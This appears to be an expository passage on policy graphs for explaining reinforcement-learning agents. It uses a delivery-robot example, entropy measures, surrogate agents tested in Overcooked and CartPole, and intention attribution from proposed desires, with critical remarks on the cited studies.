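The data also lack the colour of traffic lights. A node with a traffic light ahead therefore covers both red and green lights, and a car that obeys every signal may seem to stop at random. Choosing better predicates cannot correct this, because the colour was never recorded.

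Researchers have also started to use similar graphs for agents that run on language models. *GraphACM* (2026) merges several attempts at the same task into one graph, with states as nodes and actions as edges, and uses it to measure how consistently the agent acts. Each node includes the agent's current surroundings and a summary of what it has already learned. Without the summary, the graph could merge two visits to the same web page, and an agent that had good reason to act differently the second time, because it had new information, would look inconsistent.

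*Leveraging Trajectory Graphs for Pre-Execution Error Diagnosis in Agentic LLM Systems* (2026) argues against storing actions on the edges, because the same action then appears many times. It represents both states and actions as nodes, and uses the graph to look for errors before the agent acts. In the robot's graph, "forward" labels four separate edges and would become one node. This is convenient for a program that looks for patterns in how the agent uses an action, but the usual graph, with actions on the edges, is probably easier to follow for a person who wants to know what happens in the hall.

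### Is a policy graph proactive?

Tormos and colleagues call policy-graph explanations post-hoc, proactive and global. "Post-hoc" is correct, although they define it as explaining after the agent has acted rather than building an explanation after training. Like a distilled decision tree, the graph is a separate description of the agent unless the owner lets the agent use it to choose its actions.

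The graph as a whole, the complete table of the robot's moves, is a global explanation. It can also give local explanations, such as the answer to a question about one turn in the hall. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues say the method gives both kinds, and Topin and Veloso use their graphs to explain single decisions too.

The "proactive" label is harder to justify, because the answers to the three standard questions are reactive by Krajna and colleagues' definition. Each edge leads to a next node, so the graph contains information about what follows an action, but answering the three standard questions doesn't require it. The program would give the same answers without the "next node" column in the robot's table, because it needs only the predicates and the action counts. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues themselves say that these answers are limited to immediate results and don't account for the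 agent's goals.

Following the edges gives a proactive explanation. From the hall with a low battery, the probability that the robot turns back, charges at once and then drives forward twice to deliver is 0.8 × 0.75 × 1 × 1 = 0.6. A member of staff who sees this path can understand why the robot turns back. Topin and Veloso use the same kind of calculation to predict several steps ahead, and the Barcelona group later used it to estimate whether an agent will fulfil a stated goal.

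The calculation assumes that the next move depends only on the current node, which may be false if the predicates leave something out. It also covers only recorded events. In the robot's graph, every path eventually ends in a delivery, because the battery never ran flat during those 20 moves.

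## Detail against compactness in a policy graph

An engineer can use the delivery robot's policy graph to calculate a 60 per cent chance that a robot in the hall with a low battery will turn back, charge at once and deliver the parcel. This calculation requires a battery predicate, because without one, states with full and low batteries share a node and the graph no longer contains the path. If the graph had twenty more predicates, the same path might split into dozens of versions, each occurring once in the log.

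Adding a predicate can make a graph more accurate by separating states in which the agent acts differently. It can also make the graph less accurate, because the same recordings are spread over more nodes and each probability is estimated from fewer moves. Staff can only get an answer about the battery if the graph includes it, but nobody can read a graph with thousands of nodes. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe a trade-off between interpretability and reliability, and propose several measures for comparing different graphs of the same agent.

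### Entropy

One of these measures is entropy, which expresses uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an event with only one possible result has an entropy of zero. For a node n, the entropy of what happens next is

H(n) = −Σ P(a, n′ | n) log₂ P(a, n′ | n)

where the sum covers every action a and next node n′ that the log contains for that node. This total is the sum of two parts, H(n) = Hₐ(n) + H_w(n). The first is action entropy, the uncertainty about what the agent will do:

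Hₐ(n) = −Σ P(a | n) log₂ P(a | n)

The second is outcome entropy, the uncertainty about the next node once the action is known:

H_w(n) = −Σ P(a | n) Σ P(n′ | n, a) log₂ P(n′ | n, a)

In the robot's log of 20 moves, the robot was in the hall on a low battery five times. It turned back four times and drove on once. The action entropy of that node is 0.72 bits, and its outcome entropy is zero because each action led to only one place. A much longer log would probably show the robot turning back nine times in ten, and its battery running flat one in every five times it drove on. The action entropy would then be 0.47 bits. The outcome entropy would be 0.07 bits, which is the probability of driving on (0.1) multiplied by the entropy of the outcome when it does (0.72 bits).

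Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues calculate a figure for the whole graph by averaging over the nodes, weighting each by the share of time the agent spends there. For the log of 20 moves, the average is 0.34 bits, all of it action entropy. If the engineer removes the battery predicate, the average rises to 0.93 bits, because the robot now seems to choose between driving on and turning back for no reason.

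Now suppose the engineer keeps the battery predicate and adds a useless one, "the hall light is on", for a light that flickers at random. The robot ignores the light, so in a long enough log the action entropy would stay the same. But every move that doesn't end the run can now lead to two nodes, one with the light on and one with it off, which adds one bit of outcome entropy. In the log, 13 of the 20 moves don't end the run, so the average rises by 0.65 bits to 0.99. By total entropy, this graph is slightly worse than the one with no battery predicate, although it is far more useful to someone who wants to know why the robot turned back. It is therefore better to look at action entropy and outcome entropy separately.

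### Four levels of detail in Overcooked

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compared four discretisers on Overcooked-AI, a simplified video game in which two cooks share a small kitchen. The cooks put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, collect it in a dish and deliver it. At each step, a cook can move in one of four directions, interact with whatever is in front of it, or stay still.

The simplest discretiser, D1, describes what the cook is holding, the state of each pot, and the next move on the shortest path to each kind of object. D2 adds what the partner is holding, D3 adds the partner's compass direction, and D4 adds both. The table shows the results for an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player, in a cramped kitchen called Simple.

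| Discretiser | Information about the partner | Action entropy | Outcome entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D1 | None | 1.46 | 0.52 | 1.98 |
| D2 | Object held | 1.41 | 0.74 | 2.15 |
| D3 | Direction | 1.38 | 0.72 | 2.10 |
| D4 | Both | 1.31 | 0.90 | 2.21 |

Adding information about the partner makes the agent's actions slightly easier to predict but the next node harder to predict. The partner moves and picks things up by itself, so it affects the graph much as the flickering light does. D4 has to predict what the partner will do, which D1 leaves out, so the rise in outcome entropy doesn't mean that D4 is worse than D1 at predicting, say, whether the soup will be ready.

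Splitting nodes can lower action entropy even when the new predicate is irrelevant. For example, a node that the agent visited only once always has an action entropy of zero, because the log contains only one action for it. The experiments included an agent that chose its actions at random, which shows roughly how large this effect is. In the same kitchen, its action entropy fell from 2.57 bits with D1 to 2.54 with D4, compared with 2.58 for six equally likely actions. The trained agent's action entropy fell by 0.15 bits, so splitting alone probably doesn't explain most of that fall.

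Even so, 1.31 bits is a lot of uncertainty, about as much as picking from two or three equally likely actions at every step. The agent may choose at random some of the time, since its training method produces a stochastic policy, or it may respond to something that even D4 doesn't describe.

More detail helped even less in another kitchen, Unident_s, where the same kind of agent had trained badly and its partner did all the work. Describing the partner can't do much to explain an agent that behaves almost at random. From D1 to D4, the agent's action entropy fell from 1.86 to 1.74 bits, while its outcome entropy rose from 0.27 to 0.76.

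### How much of the graph the recordings cover

The number of possible states grows much faster than the number of predicates. In a kitchen with one pot, a cook can hold one of four things or nothing, the pot can be in one of four conditions, and there are six possible next moves towards each of six kinds of object. D1 therefore allows 5 × 4 × 6⁶ = 933,120 combinations. D4 adds what the partner is holding (five possibilities) and the partner's direction (eight), which raises the total to 37,324,800.

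Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built each graph from 1,500 games of up to 400 steps, or at most 600,000 steps in total. Even if no state had occurred twice, the games would have covered only 1.6 per cent of D4's 37 million combinations. The real coverage is better than this suggests, because many combinations are impossible. For instance, the kitchens serve only onion soup, so nobody ever holds a tomato, and the way to the onions largely determines the way to everything else. But nobody knows how many states a cook could reach, or what share of those the graph includes.

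CartPole is at the other extreme. The twelve predicates that Climent and colleagues used allow only a few dozen combinations, and their 2,000 games per agent produced up to 400,000 steps. That averages thousands of steps per node, although the agent will have visited some nodes far more often than others.

A node also needs repeated visits before its probabilities are reliable. To estimate a probability of about 0.8 to within five percentage points, with 95 per cent confidence, an engineer needs about 250 independent visits to the node. If only 5 per cent of the delivery robot's runs start with a low battery, collecting that many visits to a low-battery node takes about 5,000 runs. Each further yes-or-no predicate that splits the node evenly doubles the number of runs needed. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues point out that the states people most want explained are often the rare ones, which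 makes the problem worse.

One example comes from a kitchen called Random 0, where a counter separates the cooks. In one run, the agent stood next to the delivery area holding soup, with an onion on the counter in front of it. This state had not occurred in any of the recorded games. Instead of delivering the soup, the agent alternated between trying to interact with the onion and turning to face another way. An explanation would have been especially useful here, but the graph had no node for the state.

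A program can fall back on the most similar node, as it does when someone asks about a missing state. The Barcelona group's Overcooked tests allowed this only if the two states differed in a single predicate. If there was no such node, the program treated every action as equally likely. A very detailed graph built from too few recordings will therefore often give answers that contain no information about the agent.

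### Letting the graph choose the actions

Entropy shows how definite a graph's predictions are, but a definite prediction can still be wrong. Climent and colleagues tested their CartPole graphs more directly by building a surrogate agent that looks up its current node in the graph and takes the action listed there. If the graph has captured what matters to the original agent, the surrogate should also be able to balance the pole.

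The surrogate built on the original ten predicates dropped the pole or ran the cart off the track in a high percentage of games. Climent and colleagues suspected that the trained agent had learned to hold the pole at a slight lean while the cart moved underneath it, which none of the ten predicates described. The surrogate worked once they added two predicates for a leaning pole, which they call "stuck". They conclude that asking people whether explanations sound sensible may not be enough to reveal such a gap.

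The published definition of "stuck" can't be quite what the program used. As printed, the other predicates cover every leaning pole that is moving at all, so a leaning pole is stuck only if its angular velocity is exactly zero, which would hardly ever happen in the simulation. The program presumably used thresholds that the paper leaves out, which makes the test harder to repeat.

The full comparison covered 105 agents, each trained for between 10,000 and 70,000 steps, with a graph and a surrogate built for every one. It also included mixed agents, which picked at random between two sources of actions at each step. If the graph's actions are compatible with the original agent's strategy, mixing the two should do little harm.

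| Source of the actions | Games in which the pole stayed up for 200 steps (%) |
|---|---|
| Original network | 78.65 |
| Policy graph | 78.16 |
| Network or graph, at random | 72.95 |
| Network or random action | 5.54 |
| Random action | 0.00 |

The graph's actions were much more compatible with the network's than random actions were. But the mixture did somewhat worse than either the network or the graph alone, which suggests that their actions sometimes conflicted.

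Other results show larger differences between the original agents and their surrogates. Climent and colleagues could compare the policies game by game because all of them started from the same random positions. The correlation between the original's average cart movement and the surrogate's was only 0.26, where 1 would mean that the games fell in the same order for both. For the pole's velocity and rotation, it was 0.55. The surrogates also had a cluster of failures between about steps 25 and 50, which Climent and colleagues attribute to positions where the pole is far from upright. They conclude that the graph roughly describes the agent's general strategy but may not explain its behaviour precisely in every case.

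The average success rates of the surrogates and the original agents are nearly identical partly by coincidence. For agents trained for 10,000 to 40,000 steps, the surrogates succeeded in more than 80 per cent of games, while the original agents stayed below 80 per cent throughout. The surrogates must therefore have done worse than the originals for some of the agents trained for longer.

### Why equal reward doesn't prove equal behaviour

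In CartPole, the reward is the number of steps the pole stays up. An agent can earn the same reward with many small movements or a few large ones, on the left or right of the track.

A surrogate can also miss an important behaviour completely and lose very little reward. Suppose the delivery robot's battery runs low in five runs out of 100, and the robot always turns back when this happens. It earns 10 for a delivery in every run. A greedy graph with no battery predicate might have the robot drive forward everywhere. Its surrogate would earn 10 in the 95 runs with a full battery and an average of 4 in the other five. That averages 9.7 per run, a loss of only 3 per cent, but the surrogate would never turn back, which is the behaviour the staff member asked about.

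For Overcooked, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues define the reward gap as

ΔR = E[total reward of the original] − E[total reward of the surrogate]

so a positive gap should mean that the surrogate did worse. Their table of results appears to use the opposite sign. It gives two surrogates in Random 0 a gap of −107.99, and the original's average reward in that kitchen was 107.99. Those surrogates must have scored zero, because by the formula they would have scored exactly twice as much as the original. The table below avoids the problem by giving the surrogates' own rewards, calculated on that reading. The original agent is again the one trained with an imitation human.

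| Kitchen and original's reward | Discretiser | Action entropy | Total entropy | Surrogate's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple, 251.3 | D1 | 1.46 | 1.98 | 190.3 |
| | D2 | 1.41 | 2.15 | 216.6 |
| | D3 | 1.38 | 2.10 | 226.0 |
| | D4 | 1.31 | 2.21 | 243.9 |
| Random 0, 108.0 | D1 | 1.70 | 2.17 | 0 |
| | D2 | 1.57 | 2.25 | 0 |
| | D3 | 1.65 | 2.44 | 108.6 |
| | D4 | 1.49 | 2.40 | 116.6 |

In Simple, the lower a graph's action entropy, the better its surrogate. D1's surrogate loses about a quarter of the original agent's reward, while D4's loses only 3 per cent. This does not hold in Random 0. The graph that includes what the partner is holding has lower entropy on both measures than the graph that includes the partner's direction, yet its surrogate never scores. Choosing between these two graphs, D2 and D3, by entropy would therefore give the wrong one. The agent in that kitchen depends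 on its partner to pass onions and dishes over the counter, so it plausibly needs information about where the partner is.

The differences were smaller for an agent trained from scratch with another learning agent. In Simple, its surrogate lost 5 per cent of the original's reward with D1 and 1 per cent with D4. In Random 0, it lost 5 per cent with D1, 3 per cent with D3 and 5 per cent with D4. These losses are all whole percentages, so they probably come from rounded figures and can't support fine comparisons.

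The D4 surrogate outperforms the original agent in Random 0, but this doesn't necessarily make it a better explanation. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues warn that when a surrogate outperforms the agent, the graph may have captured a different policy from the agent's.

The Barcelona group's comparison of greedy and stochastic surrogates in Overcooked produced clearer cases. In Simple and Unident_s, the greedy surrogates consistently beat the original agents, probably because they left out occasional actions that the originals had no good reason to take. In Random 1, a kitchen with narrow corridors where the cooks can block each other, the greedy surrogates could not function properly, while the stochastic ones scored almost as well as the originals. This may be because a greedy surrogate facing a blocked corridor repeats the same move forever if its node doesn't change, whereas a stochastic one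 eventually tries something else.

Both results count against the greedy graph as an explanation. In two kitchens it describes an agent that performs better than the real one, and in the third it describes an agent that can't do the task. The group therefore recommends stochastic graphs.

One can also compare the actions directly. Liu and colleagues define fidelity as the share of the agent's actions that match those given by the graph, and they measure it over about 2,000 steps of new behaviour. This would expose the robot surrogate that never turns back if someone checked fidelity separately in the low-battery states, because the mismatch averaged over all states would again be small.

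When an agent acts at random, fidelity can also be higher for a graph that leaves out part of its behaviour. If the robot turns back nine times in ten, a greedy graph that always predicts a turn is right 90 per cent of the time. A perfect stochastic copy, which turns back equally often but independently of the robot, would match it only 82 per cent of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A fairer test for a stochastic agent would compare the graph's action probabilities with the agent's in each state.

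### The traffic-light example

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues built a small example to show how choosing a graph by entropy can lead to the wrong choice. An agent faces a traffic light that is yellow 50 per cent of the time, red 45 per cent and green 5 per cent. The agent can go up, left, down or right, and its action has no effect on the next colour. Going up earns a reward on green and a penalty on red. Going up on yellow, or going in any other direction, earns neither.

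The agent behaves perfectly. It always goes up on green, always goes left on yellow, and chooses at random between left, down and right on red. An engineer has room for only two nodes in the policy graph and has to decide which colours to merge.

| | Green separate, red and yellow merged | Red separate, yellow and green merged |
|---|---|---|
| Action entropy of the single colour | 0 | 1.58 |
| Action entropy of the merged colours | 1.22 | 0.44 |
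| Average weighted by time | 1.15 | 0.95 |
| Plain average of the two nodes | 0.61 | 1.01 |
| Chance that the surrogate goes up on green | 100% | 9% |

The first graph keeps everything that affects the reward, and its surrogate always goes up on green and never on red. The second graph mixes the rare green light with the common yellow one, so its surrogate goes up on green only one time in eleven. A greedy version would never go up. But the second graph has lower weighted entropy, so it looks better by that measure.

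The paper reports 0.89 and 0.71 bits for the two graphs, but its stated probabilities give 1.15 and 0.95. The first graph still has the higher value, so the argument holds.

The second graph scores better because entropy counts all uncertainty equally. On red, the agent's choice between three harmless actions is completely unpredictable, and giving red its own node keeps that uncertainty out of the node for yellow. Merging green with yellow adds little uncertainty because green is so rare, but the graph then loses the only behaviour that earns a reward.

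The plain average, which ignores how often each node occurs, gives the right result in this example. Liu and colleagues use an average of this kind to choose the size of a graph. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept that it can reduce the problem but object that it gives infrequent states a great deal of influence. In a large Overcooked graph, many of those states would be nodes with one or two visits, whose entropy looks low only because there is so little data.

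Singling out important states by their low action entropy doesn't solve the problem either. Liu and colleagues mark as critical the tenth of nodes where a stochastic agent's choice is most certain. In the traffic-light example, a rule like this would pick out green and yellow before red, although yellow is the one colour where the choice doesn't matter. On red, the agent must avoid going up, but its action entropy is higher because it has three equally good alternatives.

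Someone with a simulator and the reward function can find the fault by running both surrogates. An outside auditor with only a log can't run them, so they need another way to specify which actions matter. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues let the auditor supply goals, such as going up on green, and check the graph against those goals.

This problem actually occurs in the self-driving car data, which do not record the colour of traffic lights. To check whether the car stops when it should, Montese and colleagues assume that every light ahead is red, so a car that correctly drives through a green light appears to have failed to stop.

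### Choosing the number of nodes

CAPS picks the graph with the lowest combined score for value error, action entropy and number of nodes. Liu and colleagues plotted this score for graphs of different sizes and found a point beyond which the gain in accuracy was not worth the extra nodes. Both value error and entropy kept falling as the graphs grew, so without the penalty for extra nodes CAPS would have picked the largest graph.

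The designer sets the penalty's value, so the "optimal" size is partly the designer's choice. But Liu and colleagues also tested graphs of several sizes on people, using the Mountain Car task. The size the program chose gave the best combination of low entropy and correct answers. Readers had most trouble finding the right node, but once they had found it, at least 90 per cent of them could predict the agent's next action.

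In the same paper, the CAPS graphs had fidelity better than or similar to that of two earlier methods in four of five tasks. The exception was Cliffworld, where Topin and Veloso's method did better. Liu and colleagues explain that the agent there is so predictable that a method can simply memorise which action goes with which state. For an agent like that, extra detail reduces accuracy only slightly, though the graph may still be too long to read.

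An engineer doesn't have to commit to one graph size. CAPS arranges its clusters in a tree, so a reader can start with a small graph and move down a level for more detail. For graphs built from hand-written predicates, Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues recommend storing the full original states, not just the predicate values. The engineer can then build a new graph from the same recordings when someone asks a question that the current one can't answer. If the robot's log includes camera pictures, the engineer can add the predicate "beside a red door" months later.

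Montese and colleagues tried several discretisers and chose one that did well on the measures they later reported, so their scores may be somewhat inflated. Testing the final graph on drives not used in that choice would show by how much.

### Training the agent to suit a small graph

All of these methods take the agent as it is and look for a good way to group its states. *ATA* (2025), short for "abstract-train-abstract", changes the agent instead. It trains the agent with simplified, or abstract, states, which makes it easier to group many of them into one cluster afterwards. It then forms clusters in which all states have the same action. The result is a graph of the kind that Topin and Veloso introduced, with a single action for each node.

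The method came from the observation that graphs with larger clusters tended to have higher fidelity. This is surprising, since merging states usually loses information. One possible explanation is that larger clusters contain more recorded examples and leave fewer states uncovered. Another is that an agent with a simple policy produces large clusters and is also easy to predict. If so, enlarging the clusters of an agent with a complicated policy wouldn't help. Training the agent differently makes sense under the second explanation, because it can make the policy simpler.

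In the experiments, *ATA* achieved up to 26.63 per cent higher fidelity than the best existing method, and the agents still earned competitive rewards. In a user study, it improved people's accuracy in predicting the agent's behaviour by 35.7 per cent on average. The user study is encouraging because it measured what readers could do with the graph.

The drawback is that the owner has to train a new agent. An office that leases its delivery robot can't do this, and neither can an auditor who has to explain a decision a robot has already made. A graph of the retrained robot would describe a different policy, even if both robots delivered the same number of parcels.

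Grouping states by action can also move uncertainty from the agent's actions to their outcomes. The delivery robot's three-node graph, which merges the dock and the hall into one node where the robot drives forward, has no action entropy but an average of 0.61 bits of outcome entropy. The graph with the battery predicate had 0.34 bits of entropy, all of it about the robot's actions.

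## Adding goals to a policy graph

A policy graph might explain that the delivery robot turned back from the hall because its battery was low. This explanation gives the trigger for the turn but not its purpose. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare it to a cook explaining that a pot is on the hob because the pot was full of water and the hob was free. A human cook would more likely mention making carbonara. According to the psychological research they cite, about three in four explanations of intentional behaviour give reasons of this second kind.

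An extension of the policy graph lets a person propose goals that the agent might have. A program then uses the graph to calculate how likely the agent is to fulfil each goal from each node. In *Towards Explainable Agent Behaviour*, Gimenez-Abalos (2024) describes this as a step from explaining single actions to explaining the goals they serve. The next step, explaining why an agent prioritises one goal over another, was still unfinished.

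### Proposing a desire

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues call a proposed goal a desire and write it as a pair:

d = ⟨S_d, a_d⟩

S_d is a set of nodes, and a_d is the action that fulfils the desire in those nodes. For the robot, the desire to charge consists of the node "dock, low battery" and the action "charge". The desire is only a hypothesis, and the agent may never act on it in the recordings.

A desire can also be to reach a state or stay in one, but the experiments define desires by actions. Defining them this way works well in Overcooked, where a cook who holds soup and interacts with the delivery area always delivers it. It would work badly for the robot's deliveries, because "drive forward from the hall with a parcel" would count as fulfilled even if the battery ran flat on the way, so we need to define delivery there as reaching the delivery point.

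The program first checks how often the agent is in S_d and how often it takes the action a_d there. The robot was at the dock with a low battery on 4 of the 20 moves in its log, and it charged on 3 of those 4. This supports the claim that the robot desires to charge, but doesn't yet explain why it turned in the hall, where there is no charger.

### Working backwards from the goal

The intention extends a desire to nodes from which the agent is likely to fulfil it later:

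I_d(s) = Σ P(a_d | last node of p) × P(p), summed over all paths p from s to S_d

P(p) is the product of the edge probabilities along the path. I_d(s) is therefore the probability that an agent at node s will reach one of the nodes in S_d and take the fulfilling action there.

A graph with loops has infinitely many paths, so the program starts at S_d and works backwards. For the robot's desire to charge, the calculation goes as follows:

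1. Give "dock, low battery" an intention of 0.75, the probability that the robot charges there.
2. Pass this back to "hall, low battery", from which the robot reaches the dock with probability 0.8. The hall gets 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6.
3. Pass the 0.6 back to the dock, because the robot sometimes leaves the dock without charging. The dock gains 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.15 and now has 0.9.
4. Keep going round the loop. Each round adds a fifth as much as the one before, so the dock approaches 0.94 and the hall 0.75. Stop when the next amount falls below a limit, usually 0.0001.

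| Node | Share of moves | Intention to charge | Intention to deliver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall, low battery | 25% | 0.75 | 1 |
| Dock, low battery | 20% | 0.94 | 1 |
| Dock, full battery | 25% | 0 | 1 |
| Hall, full battery | 30% | 0 | 1 |

The intention to deliver is 1 everywhere because every run in this short log ends in a delivery. The intention to charge is 0 once the battery is full, since the robot then delivers its parcel and the run ends.

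The program never passes an intention back through a move that fulfils the desire. Otherwise, if the robot kept working after each delivery, the total would be the expected number of charges, which can exceed 1.

### What, how and why

To answer "What do you intend to do?", the program lists every desire whose intention at the current node is at least a set value, called the commitment threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot intends to charge and to deliver when it is in the hall with a low battery.

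To answer "How do you plan to do it?", the program repeatedly moves to the next node with the highest intention until the agent can fulfil the desire. If the agent is in the hall and wants to charge, the answer is to drive back and then charge. The plan is optimistic because it leaves out setbacks such as leaving the dock too early. Another version of the algorithm samples random paths through the graph and also reports those on which the intention drops below the threshold.

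The answer to "Why do you take this action?" depends on how the action changes the intention on average:

ΔI = Σ P(s′ | s, a) × I_d(s′) − I_d(s), summed over the possible next nodes s′

Turning back raises the robot's intention to charge from 0.75 to 0.94, so the program answers that the robot turns back in order to charge. This answer is proactive, unlike the answers to the three standard questions about a policy graph.

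*Policy Graphs and Intention* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from Simple, a cramped Overcooked kitchen. A cook holds a dish in front of a pot of finished soup, and its intention to deliver is 0.505. Collecting the soup raises this by 0.08, and the rest of the plan is to go right, go down and deliver. The starting value is so low because the other cook is near the dishes and may take one too. The other cook would then be stuck with a dish and stop cooking, and the first cook often leaves the delivery to the other.

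Some actions make sense even though they lower the intention on average. Suppose a longer log shows that when the robot is in the hall with a low battery, it turns back nine times in ten, and when it drives on, its battery runs out one time in five. If it behaves as before at the dock, its intention to deliver from the hall is 0.97. Driving on lowers the average intention to 0.8, but it leads straight to a delivery four times in five. For risky actions like this, the program reports the probability that the intention will rise and the average intention when it does. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues compare this to entering a lottery to gain money despite probably losing.

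The user still has to decide whether a gamble is a plausible reason. Almost any action has some chance of helping some goal, so a lenient user could find a purpose for nearly every action. If no desire gives an acceptable reason, the program classifies the action as unintentional. Reinforcement-learning agents often take such actions, as they may still try things at random as they did in training.

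### Choosing the commitment threshold

A sceptical user can set a high threshold, so the program attributes an intention only when the agent is very likely to fulfil it. With a lower threshold, the program explains more of the behaviour, but more of its explanations are wrong. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues measure the two effects separately. The attributed intention probability is the share of time the agent spends at nodes where the intention reaches the threshold. The expected intention is the average intention over those nodes, weighted by the time spent there.

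For the robot's desire to charge, a threshold of 0.5 includes both low-battery nodes. They cover 45 per cent of the robot's moves and have an expected intention of 0.83, so about one attribution in six is wrong. With a threshold of 0.8, only the dock qualifies, and the error rate falls to one in sixteen. But the program can then explain only 20 per cent of the moves, and the turn in the hall isn't among them.

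The expected intention is a prediction from the graph, not a count of how often the agent fulfilled its goals in new runs. If the graph leaves out something that affects the agent's behaviour, the prediction may be too high.

### The results in Overcooked

The researchers proposed three kinds of desire for the cooks: putting an onion in an empty pot, adding one to a pot that already has some, and delivering soup. They set the threshold at 0.5.

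In the kitchen called Random 0, one agent had an attributed intention 77 per cent of the time, with an expected intention of 91 per cent. Its partner, on the other side of the counter, couldn't reach the pots or the delivery area, so these desires explained none of its behaviour. Explaining the partner would require other desires, such as putting an onion on the counter.

In Simple, one cook in each pair mostly cooked and the other mostly delivered, although training rewarded only deliveries. The agents that delivered soup had a very high expected intention, but they had an attributed intention only about 15 per cent of the time. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues explain that these agents appear idle most of the time.

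The limit of 0.0001 in the calculation is probably part of the reason. By the formula alone, an agent that repeatedly delivers soup should have an intention near 1 almost everywhere, since it will eventually deliver again. But the program stops following a path once its contribution falls below the limit, so it misses deliveries that are many steps away. The graphs for these agents have about two bits of entropy per step, so a typical path becomes four times less probable with each step and falls below the limit after seven.

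A short horizon is reasonable, because "it will deliver soup eventually" explains very little. But here the horizon depends on a technical setting and on how finely the graph divides the states. It would be better to state the horizon explicitly, for example by giving the probability of a delivery within the next 20 steps.

An agent that acted at random also had a high expected intention in both kitchens, because the average includes only nodes that reach the threshold and so can never be below 0.5. At a few nodes, even random moves are likely to fulfil a desire. In Simple, the random agent spent less than 0.1 per cent of its time at such nodes. The expected intention therefore means little unless the attributed intention probability is also reasonably high.

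Both figures together can still fail to reveal a serious gap in the graph. To the researchers' surprise, the intention figures for the agent trained with an imitation human in Random 0 were similar for all four graphs, including the two whose surrogates never scored.

### What an unexplained stretch revealed

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues also plotted this agent's intentions over one game. Between about steps 200 and 280, no intention reached the threshold. In the recording, both pots held soup and the agent needed a dish to collect it. Its partner had to pass dishes over the counter but kept putting down onions instead, so the agent could not make progress whatever it did.

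The 2025 paper reports that this agent spends 80 per cent of its time waiting for onions, which largely explains why its behaviour seemed less purposeful than that of the agent with the 77 per cent figure. A reader could easily have mistaken the difference in scores for a difference in rationality.

The plot also shows intentions that the agent doesn't fulfil. Between steps 40 and 70, the agent had a high intention to cook in each of two pots, then used only one. It seemed to choose between them at random, and the researchers suggest training it to prefer a pot that isn't already cooking. In other cases, an unfulfilled intention may mean that the agent has a goal nobody proposed, or that the discretiser has merged states in which it behaves differently. An engineer has to examine the recording to find out which.

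### Applying the method to recorded drives

Montese and colleagues applied the same method to their graph of urban driving. The recordings were of human drivers, but the method still works because it requires only observed behaviour. They proposed safe desires, such as keeping in lane, and unsafe ones, such as ignoring a stop sign. At a threshold of 0.5, the car had at least one attributed intention 75.7 per cent of the time, and the expected intention was 92.0 per cent.

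Most of this high total comes from lane keeping. A car fulfils that desire if it is moving forwards in its lane, with no turn coming up, and goes straight, accelerates or brakes. That covers most ordinary driving, so the total is not very informative. Proposing even broader desires could raise it further.

The car had an intention to stop or brake for pedestrians at a crossing 1.0 per cent of the time, with an expected intention of 83.6 per cent. In the remaining cases, the driver may have steered round the pedestrians, or they may have been in another lane. The intention to ignore a stop sign applied 3.2 per cent of the time, with an expected intention of 90.2 per cent. However, the definition covers any action near a sign other than braking or stopping, so it may include drivers who hadn't begun to brake yet.

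In one scene, the car began to change lanes soon after joining a main road, but the corresponding intention appeared only later. Montese and colleagues traced the delay to a lane divider missing from the dataset's map.

The same scene shows how an explanation can fail when nobody proposes the right goal. The driver braked when another car cut in, but the list of desires didn't include avoiding a collision. The explanation the program generated was that braking had a 20 per cent chance of raising the intention to change lanes to the left by 0.008. Montese and colleagues considered this increase negligible and suggested that the driver was probably avoiding an obstacle. Someone who hadn't seen the scene might have taken the explanation more seriously.

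Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues object to solving this problem by searching for goals automatically from statistics alone. They argue that such a search could pick up accidental correlations, and that users would then have to work out why an agent should have those goals. People already understand the goals they propose themselves.

### Is a probable result a purpose?

Suppose the delivery robot leaves tyre marks on the carpet every time it crosses the hall. If someone proposed "mark the carpet" as a desire, the intention for that desire would be 1 whenever the robot left the dock with a full battery, even though few people would call marking the carpet the purpose of the trip.

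*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) offers a stricter definition, which separates desired effects from accidental side effects. An intermediate result also counts as intended if it helps to bring about the desired one. In one of the paper's examples, a robot surgeon operates to save a patient, and the surgery causes the patient's death, which the robot did not intend. By this definition, charging is intended because it helps with the delivery, but marking the carpet is not. A policy graph can't make this distinction, because in the graph both are just events that tend to happen.

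The law sometimes takes a broader view of intent. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) explains that people can intend a side effect without desiring it if it is extremely likely. For example, someone who bombs a plane for the insurance money also intends the deaths. A high probability in the graph would be relevant evidence, but the paper adds that the agent must have foreseen the result, which the graph can't establish.

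The same paper holds that intent should not depend on success, but intention in a policy graph does depend on it. Suppose we define charging as reaching a full battery, and the robot's charger breaks. The robot still drives to the dock and tries to charge, but its intention to charge would be zero in a graph of its new behaviour.

Montese (2026) notes in *Explaining Agent Intentions* that the intention value combines how much the agent favours a goal with how feasible the goal is. To separate the two, Montese proposes the potential intention, the highest intention the agent could reach if it chose every action to serve that goal. In the hall with a low battery, the robot's potential intention to charge is 1, because it could always turn back and charge. Its actual intention is 0.75, so the shortfall comes from its own choices. If the charger were broken, both values would be zero because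 of the environment, not the robot's choices.

This is an improvement, but it doesn't help with the carpet, where both values are 1. The work is still in progress, and Montese wants to extend it to agents with several goals that may conflict, such as a driver who gives up a lane change for safety. The existing method calculates each intention separately, so it can't show which one took priority.

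Other researchers doubt that behaviour alone can establish an agent's goals. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that behavioural measures depend on the assumptions in their definitions of goals and agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) cites a proof that differences between an agent's internal model and the real environment limit what observers can infer about its goals. For example, if staff moved the charger and the robot kept driving to the old spot, an observer might wrongly conclude that its goal was to reach that spot. Looking for a plan inside the network, as Bush and colleagues did, could help in such cases.

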